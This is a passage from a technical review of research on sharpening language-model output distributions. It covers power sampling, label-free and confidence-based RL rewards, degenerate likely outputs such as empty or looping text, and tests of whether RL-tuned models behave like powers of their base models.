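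The next table gives the same average for four models. "Format only" keeps the penalty but sets α to 1. GRPO used correct answers for the same kind of training problems. All trained models generated at a temperature of 1.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.9 | 20.9 | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Low temperature | 9.8 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 35.9 |
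| Format only | – | 29.9 | – | 36.2 |
| PowerFlow | 19.9 | 34.3 | 22.9 | 42.2 |
| GRPO | 18.1 | 32.8 | 22.3 | 42.4 |

PowerFlow matched or slightly beat GRPO on all four models, though its training needed no correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, about 11 of the 17 points gained came from learning the answer format rather than from sharpening. For the Llama model, PowerFlow and GRPO each scored within about a point of low-temperature sampling.

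In the PowerFlow tests, lowering the temperature alone raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.1% to 50.0% on MATH-500. Task-reward training brought the same model to 51.5% in the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, which had no low-temperature baseline. The prompts and token limits differed, but most of the gain from task-reward training could come from more concentrated next-token choices. The competition results are harder to explain this way because beam search did not reproduce them.

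An exponent below 1 flattens the distribution instead. Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with α = 0.5 on prompts for poems, stories and jokes. All four models gave responses that varied more in meaning and received higher quality ratings from another language model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measure of variety rose from 0.190 to 0.217 and the quality rating from 0.615 to 0.654. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1 gave nearly the same variety but slightly lower quality. The results are consistent with the idea that preference tuning had sharpened the models too much for creative writing, although ratings from a single automatic judge are weak evidence about literary quality.

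### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Before these methods, two groups proposed training on a model's confidence. Zhao and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), used a reward called self-certainty. Prabhudesai and colleagues, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), used low entropy. As *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* sets them out, the two rewards are

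$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big),$$

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and H is Shannon entropy.

Both are per-token averages, so short responses have no built-in advantage. But they depend on q, the model in training, whereas the likelihood reward in the earlier experiments came from a frozen model. Training can so raise the reward for a response by making the model more certain of it, whether or not the response is right.

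Researchers treat gains from training on a model's own likelihood as support for sharpening. This reward contains no information about correct answers, so they infer that whatever improved must already have been present in the model in some form. That inference is reasonable for those training runs, but it does not show that training with labels improves models in the same way.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One of them, majority voting, rewards responses that agree with the model's most common answer. Training on this reward at first matched or exceeded training on correct answers in three mathematics competitions, but then accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise. Tuning four training settings changed when this happened but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about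 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers. The entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a model assigns very high probability to the next word in a phrase it keeps repeating. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

Training on single problems can show whether a confidence reward corrects a model's answers or amplifies the ones it already favors. The model was trained separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems with this reward. In 22 cases, its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more certain. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

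Training on a wrong answer could still improve the answer to another problem. In a follow-up, the model trained one at a time on six problems for which its highest-reward response was usually wrong. Its greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. These were favourable cases, because both answers had also become correct in the first test. Even so, they show that test scores can improve without a correct signal on the training problems.

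Gains from label-free training also varied between model families. Chen and colleagues tested the models that Zhao and colleagues had released. Training on self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average across six benchmarks to 19.0%, almost double the 9.8% it scored with low-temperature sampling. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 22.4%, only half a point above low-temperature sampling. GRPO did no better on that Llama model, so the small gain is not specific to confidence rewards.

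### Rewards unrelated to correctness

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves even when trained on random or wrong rewards, which measure neither correctness nor confidence. *Sharpen Without Search* cites this result as a reason to give replications on other model families as much weight as its own results on that model.

The contamination studies by Wu and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues limit what we can conclude from such gains. A random or wrong reward can raise a benchmark score by making a model recall memorized answers more consistently, but random rewards did not reliably help on new problems. Given the PowerFlow ablation, it is also possible that almost any training that teaches a model to finish in the expected format will raise its score.

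When a method improves a Qwen model without labels, the first explanations to rule out are memorization, answer format and temperature. Showing that the method improves reasoning requires testing it on new problems and a second model family.

### What a change of reward can isolate

When two training runs differ only in their reward, the gap in accuracy measures how much the information in the reward helps under those training conditions. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, training on correctness gave higher accuracy on every competition tested than even the best checkpoint from likelihood training. This counts against the accuracy claim, that sharpening alone can match a tuned model's single-response score.

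The same experiment gives little evidence of how task reward changed the model's distribution. Task-reward training raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%, but likelihood training, stopped early, raised it to 60.0% without using any information about correct answers in its updates. A higher pass@16 is therefore not enough to show new capability or to distinguish the two kinds of training. The study did not compare the models' rankings of individual responses.

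These results also may not hold for large-scale training. The largest model trained in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, the problems were mostly mathematical, and training responses rarely exceeded 4,096 tokens. Mittal and colleagues call for tests with longer responses and a mixture of tasks. Label-free and labelled rewards looked alike early in training and separated later, so a 300-step run, like the one that compared distillation with GRPO, may end before the difference appears.

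## When likely responses are correct and when they are degenerate

Sampling or training without labels can raise accuracy only where the model's probabilities favour correct responses. For the power distribution, this condition has an exact form for each problem.

### The condition for a single problem

Fix a prompt. Let $Z_C$ be the sum of $p(y)^{\alpha}$ over all correct responses and $Z_I$ the same sum over all incorrect ones. If P(α) is the probability that a response from the power distribution is correct, the odds of success are $P/(1-P) = Z_C/Z_I$. Differentiating the logarithm of the first sum gives

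$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log Z_C = \frac{\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p(y)^{\alpha}\log p(y)}{Z_C} = \mu_C(\alpha),$$

which is the mean log-probability of correct responses under the power distribution. The second sum gives the corresponding mean $\mu_I$ for incorrect responses. The log-odds of success therefore change at the rate $\delta = \mu_C - \mu_I$. Converting from log-odds back to probability gives

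$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha).$$

This is the covariance rule from Tomihari and Sato for answers that are either right or wrong. The sign of δ determines whether more sharpening helps or hurts. The factor P(1 − P) is close to zero when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so a small change in α has little effect on those problems.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, also work out how the gap δ changes. Its rate of change is the variance of log-probability among correct responses minus the variance among incorrect ones. As α grows without limit, δ approaches the log-probability of the best-scoring correct response minus that of the best-scoring incorrect one. The gap can thus start with one sign and end with the other. The table gives it for three of the earlier examples and a new one:

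| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | δ at α = 1 | δ in the limit | Accuracy at α = 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.30 | Seven at 0.10 | +1.10 | +1.10 | 30%, 56%, 92% |
| One at 0.10 | One at 0.30, six at 0.10 | −0.37 | −1.10 | 10%, 6%, 1% |
| Three at 0.20 | One at 0.25, 150 at 0.001 | +1.85 | −0.22 | 60%, 66%, 55% |
| One at 0.20, 300 at 0.001 | Five at 0.10 | −2.49 | +0.69 | 50%, 45%, 76% |

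In the first row, the slope at α = 1 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.10, or 0.23, so raising α to 1.1 adds a little over two percentage points. In the second row, the slope is −0.03. The last row could describe a problem whose solution has one standard wording and hundreds of rare ones. Mild sharpening takes probability from the rare wordings first, so accuracy falls to about 38% near α = 1.5, then rises as the standard wording becomes dominant. A test at a single exponent could therefore be misleading about the effect of sharpening on that problem.

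### Choosing the exponent for each problem

Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH-500 problems at exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and found that the best exponent varied by problem. The model did best on one problem only at 16, but reached perfect accuracy on another at 2. The best single exponent for all the problems was 2, and its average accuracy was 13 points lower than that from using the best exponent for each problem. With an exponent of 4, the gap was 17 points. Part of this gap is noise, because the highest of five measured accuracies tends to overstate the true one.

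A sampler cannot compute δ without knowing which responses are correct. Adaptive Power Sampling uses agreement instead. It starts at α = 4 and draws four responses with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. Each response i gets a score $v_i$, the fraction of the other responses that reach the same final answer, and a standardized log-probability $z_i$. The update is

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - \bar v)\,z_i,$$

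where N is the number of responses and $\bar v$ the average score. The program keeps α between 1 and 8.

Suppose the four responses have log-probabilities of −20, −22, −24 and −30. α rises to about 4.5 if only the least likely response gives a different answer from the other three, and falls to about 3.6 if only the most likely one does. After at most 12 responses, the program takes a majority vote among those it drew at the final exponent.

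Xiao and colleagues report that their adaptive method, applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores 81.4% on MATH-500, 62.8% on HumanEval and 42.9% on GPQA, 4.0 to 6.6 points above power sampling with α fixed at 4. On deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, the fixed exponent raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 49.2% to 49.4%, while the adaptive method reached 54.9%.

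These comparisons are between a vote over several responses and methods that return only one. Ji and colleagues had already reached 78.9% on MATH-500 with the same model by voting over 16 ordinary responses, so voting alone could explain much of the gain. On HumanEval, accuracy was 58.5% with four responses, which are too few for the exponent to change. It rose to 64.6% with 16, but extra responses improve both the vote and the choice of exponent, so varying the sample budget doesn't separate the two effects either. The method also relies on agreement between responses, which is misleading whenever the model keeps making the same mistake.

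The derivative is also useful in training. GRPO learns most from a prompt when about half of the sampled responses are correct, so Xiao and colleagues chose an exponent of 1, 2 or 4 for each training prompt to bring the success rate close to one half. After 80 updates, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.6% on MATH-500, against 52.0% with ordinary GRPO. The method took 41% more time, and when both methods trained for nearly the same time, its lead was 2.2 points.

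### Likely problems and likely responses

A model's log-probabilities can predict correctness very well across a benchmark even when sharpening cannot change its accuracy, because sharpening only moves probability between responses to the same prompt. Suppose every response to an easy problem has a log-probability of −20 and 90% of them are correct, while every response to a hard problem has a log-probability of −60 and 20% are correct. Likelihood predicts correctness across the two problems, but δ is zero within each one, so no exponent changes the accuracy.

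*When are likely answers right?* measured how likelihood relates to correctness in Qwen and OLMo models, both across prompts and among responses to the same prompt. Across MATH-500 problems, likelihood and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated for Qwen3-8B-Base when responses were sorted into ten groups by likelihood. Among responses to the same prompt, correlations were often weak and could be positive or negative, though they tended to be larger where the model was more accurate. Changing a decoding method's settings to produce more probable text lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

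In the same work, the covariance rule covers any numerical property of a response, not only correctness. For example, if longer responses to a prompt have lower log-probabilities, raising α makes responses shorter on average, whether or not shorter responses are better.

### Short and empty outputs

Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If a translation model gives an immediate end token a probability of 0.0001, the empty translation is more probable than a 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6, because 0.6²⁰ is about 0.00004.

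Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that a model's most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. They used an exact search, which finds the most probable translation and abandons any partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, and it did better because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

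A larger model reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8%. Even when Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 30% to 50% as long.

Even a model that has learned its training data perfectly can have this problem. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, point out that a tiny amount of repetitive noise in the data is enough to cause it. Suppose one training text in 10,000 is blank, and the rest are good texts so varied that each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A perfect model of this data would rarely produce a blank text, but the blank text would still be 10¹⁶ times more probable than any one of the good texts. At α = 4, the power distribution would almost always produce the blank text.

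Yoshida and Goyal found several kinds of degenerate text among LLaMA-7B's most probable outputs. When they instead searched for the most probable output of a given length, the results were more fluent and stayed closer to the topic. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable outputs of LLaMA models are still often empty, especially when the request is open-ended. When an instruction-tuned version's most probable output is not empty, it is usually good. The bias towards short text also appears in the 2026 experiments, where models trained on likelihood learned to stop early. Talwar and colleagues say Power-RLOO's outputs collapsed for the same reason.

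### Repetition and the likelihood trap

Repetition is the other common failure. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used several decoding methods to generate 5,000 passages each from GPT-2 Large. Repetition occurred in 73.7% of passages from greedy decoding and 28.9% from beam search, compared with 0.3% of passages written by people. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each word was about 8% for human text and about 68% for beam search text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that good writing is never the most predictable because people avoid stating the obvious.

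Loops persist because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of repeating it in more than 90% of cases, and further repetitions raised it again. If each token of a loop has probability 0.99 and each token of a proof has probability 0.9, a thousand tokens of the loop have a total log-probability of −10 nats and a thousand tokens of the proof have −105 nats, which makes the loop about 10⁴¹ times as probable.

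Newer models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while the model that generated its training data looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

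The difference between student and teacher suggests an explanation. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell the right step from four other plausible ones splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice, and cooling to α = 4 raises its share from 30% to 81%. The student's uncertainty about which step to take therefore leads the sharpened student to restate the fact most of the time, although before sharpening it tried a next step 70% of the time.

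Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the students' responses stayed longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues regard higher temperature as a stopgap. Models pruned of some parameters to save computation also get stuck in loops. In a test on repeated sentences, *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that the probability of the next repeated token quickly approached its maximum.

Length and loops do not fully explain why highly likely text can be poor. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate GPT-2 continuations that were all 30 tokens long. Ratings rose with log-probability up to a point and then fell. The researchers call this pattern the likelihood trap. The 2020 preprint of the study also introduced selective sampling, which approximates temperature applied to whole texts, more than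 five years before Karan and Du's sampler.

### What dividing by length changes

Length normalization replaces a response's log-probability with its average per token. Suppose a 20-token guess has a log-probability of −8 and a 600-token solution has −60. The guess scores 52 nats higher on total log-probability, but the solution scores higher on the average, with −0.1 against −0.4.

Averaging log-probability over tokens removes the reward for stopping early but rewards padding with predictable text. Adding 600 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each to the solution raises its average from −0.1 to −0.055, although its total falls by 6 nats. Averaging also doesn't change the ranking of equally long responses, so it cannot fix a likelihood trap at a fixed length.

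In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation tests, length normalization raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on the sentences they could search exactly, close to the 37.0 that beam search reached without normalization. The normalized translations were about the right length, but finding the best-scoring one still gave no advantage over beam search.

A distribution sharpened by average log-probability per token is not a power distribution, because its exponent depends on the length of the response. If the weight of a response is $p(y)^{\kappa/|y|}$, matching α = 4 for a 600-token response requires κ = 2,400, which gives a 20-token response an exponent of 120.

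### One answer reached by many responses

A majority vote counts all the responses that reach an answer, so sharpening, which favors individually likely responses, can hurt the vote. It did so in seven of the nine settings that Yang and colleagues tested. The vote is over final answers on their competition mathematics and university physics benchmarks, while on their programming benchmark a similarity measure picks the most typical program. The largest loss, 18.5 points, was for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on the mathematics problems, where weighting the eight responses per problem to imitate α = 4 lowered the score from 34.1% to 15.7%.

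A single ordinary response from that model scored 21.5%, so the weighted vote tended to select worse responses than a random draw would. In seven of the nine settings, however, the weighted vote beat a single response, which fits the usual finding that sharpening improves single-response accuracy. It still helped less than giving all eight responses equal votes.

In one representative setting, sharpening raised the probability of a correct response from 43.3% to 46.4%. On the same problems, the correct answer went from leading the strongest competing answer by an average of 13 points to trailing it by 7. Yang and colleagues call this a coverage mismatch, because sharpening concentrates weight on a few dominant responses while a vote needs support from many. They use "dose mismatch" to describe how the same exponent has very different effects on different problems.

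A pool of eight responses can illustrate both. The most likely response, with a log-probability of −40, is wrong. Three correct responses follow at −42, −43 and −44, and four more responses between −50 and −53 each give a different wrong answer. In a second problem, the order is the same but all the gaps are a tenth as large. Since the pool comes from the base model, imitating α = 4 means weighting each response by the cube of its probability:

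| Share of the vote | Equal votes | α = 4, wide gaps | α = 4, narrow gaps | SoftSat, either problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 37.5% | 0.3% | 53% | 43% |
| Most likely wrong answer | 12.5% | 99.7% | 42% | 14% |
| Four other wrong answers, total | 50% | under 0.1% | 6% | 43% |

The last column shows the repair that Yang and colleagues propose, Relative-Rank SoftSat. It ignores the size of the gaps and uses only each response's rank, u, which is the fraction of the pool that is no more likely than that response. Before rescaling and clipping, the weight is

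$$\exp\left[\beta\left(1-\left(1-\min\{u/m,\,1\}\right)^2\right)\right],$$

with β = 1 and m = 0.75. The weight stops rising at u = 0.75, so no response can dominate because of an extreme likelihood.

With these settings and eight responses, the largest weight is only about 1.5 times the smallest, so SoftSat is nearly an ordinary majority vote. It avoids the damage from sharpening mostly because it sharpens very little. Its scores were therefore close to those of equal votes, ranging from 1.0 point below to 1.5 points above. It beat equal votes in five settings and tied in one.

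Yang and colleagues checked their weighting on 1,118 question-answering examples. A weighted vote within one SMC run and an equal vote over eight separate runs agreed on 99.6% of them. But SMC had already steered the weighted responses towards the power distribution, so this check did not test the weighting of ordinary responses, which the main results rely on.

### Sharpening the reasoning and the answer separately

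*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate exponents for the reasoning and the answer. The method samples reasoning from a mildly sharpened distribution, averages the answer probabilities over the samples, and then sharpens the average. When the reasoning exponent is 1, the target distribution is the one Arzhantsev and colleagues proposed, which approaches a majority vote over unlimited samples as the answer exponent grows.

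Wang and colleagues chose exponents between 1.001 and 1.25 for reasoning, and never above 1.025 for AIME problems. Even exponents this close to 1 matter when the reasoning is long. If two lines of reasoning differ by 200 nats in log-probability, an exponent of 1.005 multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.7, while an exponent of 4 multiplies them by e⁶⁰⁰.

For Qwen3-8B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the full method raised accuracy from 55.6% to 77.2%. More than half of the gain came from a separate answer stage, which makes the model answer even when its reasoning reaches the token limit. That stage alone raised accuracy to 67.8%. Adding sharpening only to the answer gave 77.2%, so sharpening the reasoning added nothing to final accuracy. It raised the average accuracy of the candidate answers from 66.5% to 71.8%, but the share of problems with at least one correct candidate among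 32 fell from 82.8% to 78.3%.

### Tasks that suit sharpening

The same study ran an SMC power sampler on reasoning models that write long solutions. Each cell gives single-response accuracy in percent with ordinary sampling, then with power sampling:

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | HumanEval | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.0 → 77.7 | 50.0 → 49.8 | 85.0 → 84.1 | 59.4 → 48.9 |
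| Qwen3-8B | 71.7 → 75.5 | 50.7 → 50.3 | 83.7 → 86.0 | 55.6 → 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70.5 → 77.7 | 40.4 → 44.6 | 77.0 → 78.0 | 39.4 → 34.4 |

Wang and colleagues found that power sampling helped all three models on MATH-500 and hurt all three on AIME, even though they used different exponents for different models and benchmarks. The MATH-500 gains may be partly due to the 4,224-token limit, since a method that favours shorter responses finishes within the limit more often. Arzhantsev and colleagues, who allowed 8,192 tokens, found that power sampling hurt performance on MATH-500.

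On a problem that a model usually solves, its most probable line of reasoning tends to be correct, and sharpening removes the scattered errors. On a hard problem, the most probable response is more often a loop or a familiar method that does not apply. Across the models and benchmarks in *When are likely answers right?*, the strength of the link between likelihood and correctness correlated with accuracy, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for tuned ones.

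The relationship between likelihood and correctness also depends on the task. For Qwen3-8B-Base, likelihood predicted correctness most strongly on MATH-500 and more weakly on GPQA, HumanEval and two other question-answering benchmarks. The correlation was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its response. The tuned models had a small positive correlation there, so training can change the base model's tendency to assign higher likelihood to text that ignores the instructions.

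Sharpening is least suitable for open-ended writing. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so concentrating the distribution on that answer loses nothing. A story has countless good versions, but each is extremely improbable, and far less probable than individual texts that are empty, generic or repetitive. An exponent that removes careless arithmetic errors would therefore also remove most good stories.

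## Measuring whether a tuned model is a power of its starting model

Under the power claim, the probabilities that a tuned model q and its starting model p give to any response y to a prompt x satisfy

$$\log q(y \mid x) = \alpha \log p(y \mid x) - \log Z_\alpha(x),$$

where $Z_\alpha(x)$ is the normalizer. On a plot of tuned against starting log-probabilities, the responses to one prompt fall on a straight line with slope α. Other prompts have lines at other heights but with the same slope. The lines always rise, so tuning never changes the order of two responses.

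In theory, a right-or-wrong reward does not generally produce such lines. But real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, so only measurement can show how close tuned models come.

### Why full responses make a poor test

The log p and log q of a response are easy to compute, but the normalizer is unknown, so a test has to compare responses to the same prompt, for which the normalizer cancels. If two responses' starting log-probabilities differ by 2 nats and α is 1.5, their tuned log-probabilities must differ by 3 nats. The test needs several responses per prompt, and a few dozen samples cover only a tiny part of what either model could write.

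Response length can distort the slope. Suppose an average token has a log-probability of −0.3 in the starting model and −0.1 in the tuned one. Responses of 200 to 1,000 tokens then lie near a line with a slope of one third, which looks like flattening even though the tuned model is more certain of its tokens.

Final answers are easier to compare than full responses, but their probabilities don't follow the same power rule. Many responses can reach the same answer, and raising their probabilities to a power before adding them gives a different result from adding them first and then raising the sum to that power.

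### A direct test on chess moves

Shen and colleagues tested the power claim on chess, where a program can list every legal move and compute its probability. They trained a 50-million-parameter model first on 4.6 billion tokens of human games, then on synthetic reasoning traces, and finally with GRPO on puzzles. Each trace lists possible continuations of the game as moves, and the model writes a trace before choosing its move.

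Different traces can lead to different moves. For each puzzle, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 traces from each model, computed the probabilities of all legal moves after each trace, and averaged them. Call the averages for position s $p_s$ before reinforcement learning and $q_s$ after it. They then looked for the exponent that brings the first closest to the second:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \sum_s \mathrm{KL}(q_s \,\|\, p_{s,\alpha}),$$

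where $p_{s,\alpha}$ is $p_s$ raised to the power α and renormalized. The share of the change that this exponent explains is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_s \mathrm{JS}(q_s, p_{s,\alpha^*})}{\sum_s \mathrm{JS}(q_s, p_s)},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. A share of 1 means that the power matches the tuned model exactly, and 0 means that it comes no closer than the starting model did.

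A second fit uses log-probabilities. From each move's log-probability, it subtracts the average over all legal moves in that position, which removes the normalizer. An exact power would then give a straight line through zero with slope α. The table shows both fits:

| Change | Exponent, one for all positions | Exponent, median position | Share explained, one exponent | Share explained, median position | Slope | R² |
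|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to supervised tuning | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Supervised tuning to RL step 50 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| To RL step 100 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| To RL step 250 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| To RL step 500 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| To RL step 750 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

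Reinforcement learning sharpened the move distribution on average. The final exponent of 1.35 would turn move probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 68%, 26% and 6%. This is mild compared with Karan and Du's exponent of 4, which would give 94%, 6% and 0.1%.

A single exponent explains only 17% of the change from the starting model to the tuned model. Fitting a separate exponent at each position raises the median share to 49%, but it gives up the claim that one exponent describes the whole model. The middle half of the fitted exponents runs from 1.14 to 2.81. A power explains at least 93% of the change in a quarter of positions and at most 8% in another quarter.

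The R² of 0.56 is higher than the share of 0.17 because R² also reflects what training left unchanged. A model unchanged by training would have a slope of 1 and an R² of 1. As training continued, the slope rose while R² fell from 0.68 to 0.56, so the model became sharper but a straight line fitted it less well.

The slope is also lower than the exponent, probably because the two fits weight moves differently. The KL fit gives most weight to moves that are likely under the tuned model, while the regression weights every legal move equally, including poor moves with tiny probabilities. Averages over 128 traces estimate these tiny probabilities badly, so the regression would show some scatter even if the tuned model were an exact power of its starting model.

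Reinforcement learning sharpened the distribution, but supervised tuning flattened it, with a fitted exponent of 0.57. A power explains almost none of the change from supervised tuning. (The share of the change explained can be negative because the fit minimizes KL divergence rather than Jensen–Shannon divergence.) If both stages were exact powers, their exponents would multiply to about 0.77, and the final model would still be flatter than the pretrained one. The fits are too poor to take that number literally, but the result clearly depends on which model is treated as the starting model.

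### Easy and hard puzzles

Shen and colleagues also sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. The three main categories differ in whether a power above one could produce them:

| Category | What happened | Possible under a power above one |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified correct move | The correct move was already among the top three and gained probability | Yes |
| Correct move raised from the tail | The correct move had less than 5% and was outside the top three, then entered it | No |
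| Amplified wrong move | The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that had ranked first gained probability | Yes |

On easy puzzles, most changes amplified correct moves. On harder ones, the other two categories became more common. In one puzzle from the hardest group, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. Supervised tuning spread the probability over many moves, with little on the correct one. Reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, although a wrong move kept a substantial share.

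Such reversals count against the power claim for moves, but not against the coverage claim. A move with a 4% probability appears at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, so the starting model could easily have produced it.

Because the test averages over traces, it can't rule out that the full responses follow a power. In the earlier four-response example, suppose that the response starting with *a* leads to one move and the three starting with *b* all lead to another. Raising the response probabilities to the power α = 2 and renormalizing reverses the order of the two moves, even though the responses follow an exact power. The chess results, which come from one small model, show that the averaged move probabilities are not a power of their starting values. They don't show whether the joint probabilities of traces and moves are a power of theirs.

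### How probable tuned responses are under the starting model

For ordinary language models, the available measurements are less direct. Yue and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for predictable text. For each of two AIME 2024 problems, they generated 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version trained with RLVR. The base model assigned the trained model's responses perplexities in the lower part of the range it assigned to its own.

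Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have produced these responses, which is the coverage claim. The result also fits the power claim, because a power above one raises the average log-probability of responses under the starting model. But any training that selects tidy, predictable solutions would also raise it, and two problems are a very small sample.

A per-token average can also hide a rare but decisive token. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a base probability of one in a million instead of nearly one, the perplexity rises by only about 1.4%, yet the base model is a million times less likely to write that response. Such tokens seem to be uncommon. At positions where the base and trained models differed strongly, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that only about 5% of the trained model's top choices had a base probability below 0.01.

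Results differ for agents that act over many steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured the negative log-likelihood of actions under the base model on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The average was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The trained agent's actions were thus somewhat less likely under the base model on average, whereas a power above one should make complete responses more likely. The two ranges overlapped substantially, so the trained agent's individual actions remained plausible for the base model. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents' earlier actions led them into different situations.

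The change is also uneven within a response. According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), the base and RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-7B differ more before the first complete calculation than during later calculations. On a measure that combines traces from both models, the gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 nats per token across six benchmarks. This is compatible with a power distribution over whole responses, whose lookahead factor matters most when a choice affects much of the later text.

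### Which correct proofs gain probability

Comparing the same responses before and after training is a better test, because the power claim predicts which ones should gain. Raising p to the power α multiplies the probability of a response by $p(y)^{\alpha-1}/Z_\alpha$. For α above 1, this factor is greater than one exactly when

$$\log p(y) > -H_\alpha(p),$$

where $H_\alpha(p)$ is the Rényi entropy of the distribution over responses. Every response above this threshold gains, and every response below it loses.

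In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) made such a comparison for formal theorem proving. The proof checker Lean verifies every step, so a model cannot earn a reward by guessing a final answer. They trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO, using 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. For each of the first 800 theorems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and counted how often training had raised the probability of a proof at each rank.

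GRPO often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. This is what we would expect if the tuned model were a power of the starting model. A power would also favour likely wrong proofs over unlikely ones, but the study counted only correct proofs. It also recorded only whether each probability rose, not by how much, so its results can't be used to estimate the slope of the tuned model's log-probabilities against the starting model's.

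Neglecting unlikely proofs also affects coverage. If a theorem's correct proofs have a total probability of 1/512, raising that probability by a fifth adds only 0.04 percentage points to pass@1 but about 7 points to pass@512. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved results for up to 16 attempts, but the starting model did better with many attempts.

He and colleagues attribute the bias toward likely proofs to the optimizer rather than to the GRPO objective itself. They reversed it by reducing the reward for the more likely correct proofs by up to a quarter and making two passes over each batch. After training on 11,000 theorems with this method, the model proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. The developer's reinforcement-learned version reached 87.5%, but its training set is unpublished and might overlap with the test.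 The sharpening pattern therefore comes from particular training recipes, and a modest change can remove it.

### Crossovers at large k

The largest body of evidence concerns pass@k. Yue and colleagues followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing. All figures are percentages:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
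|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
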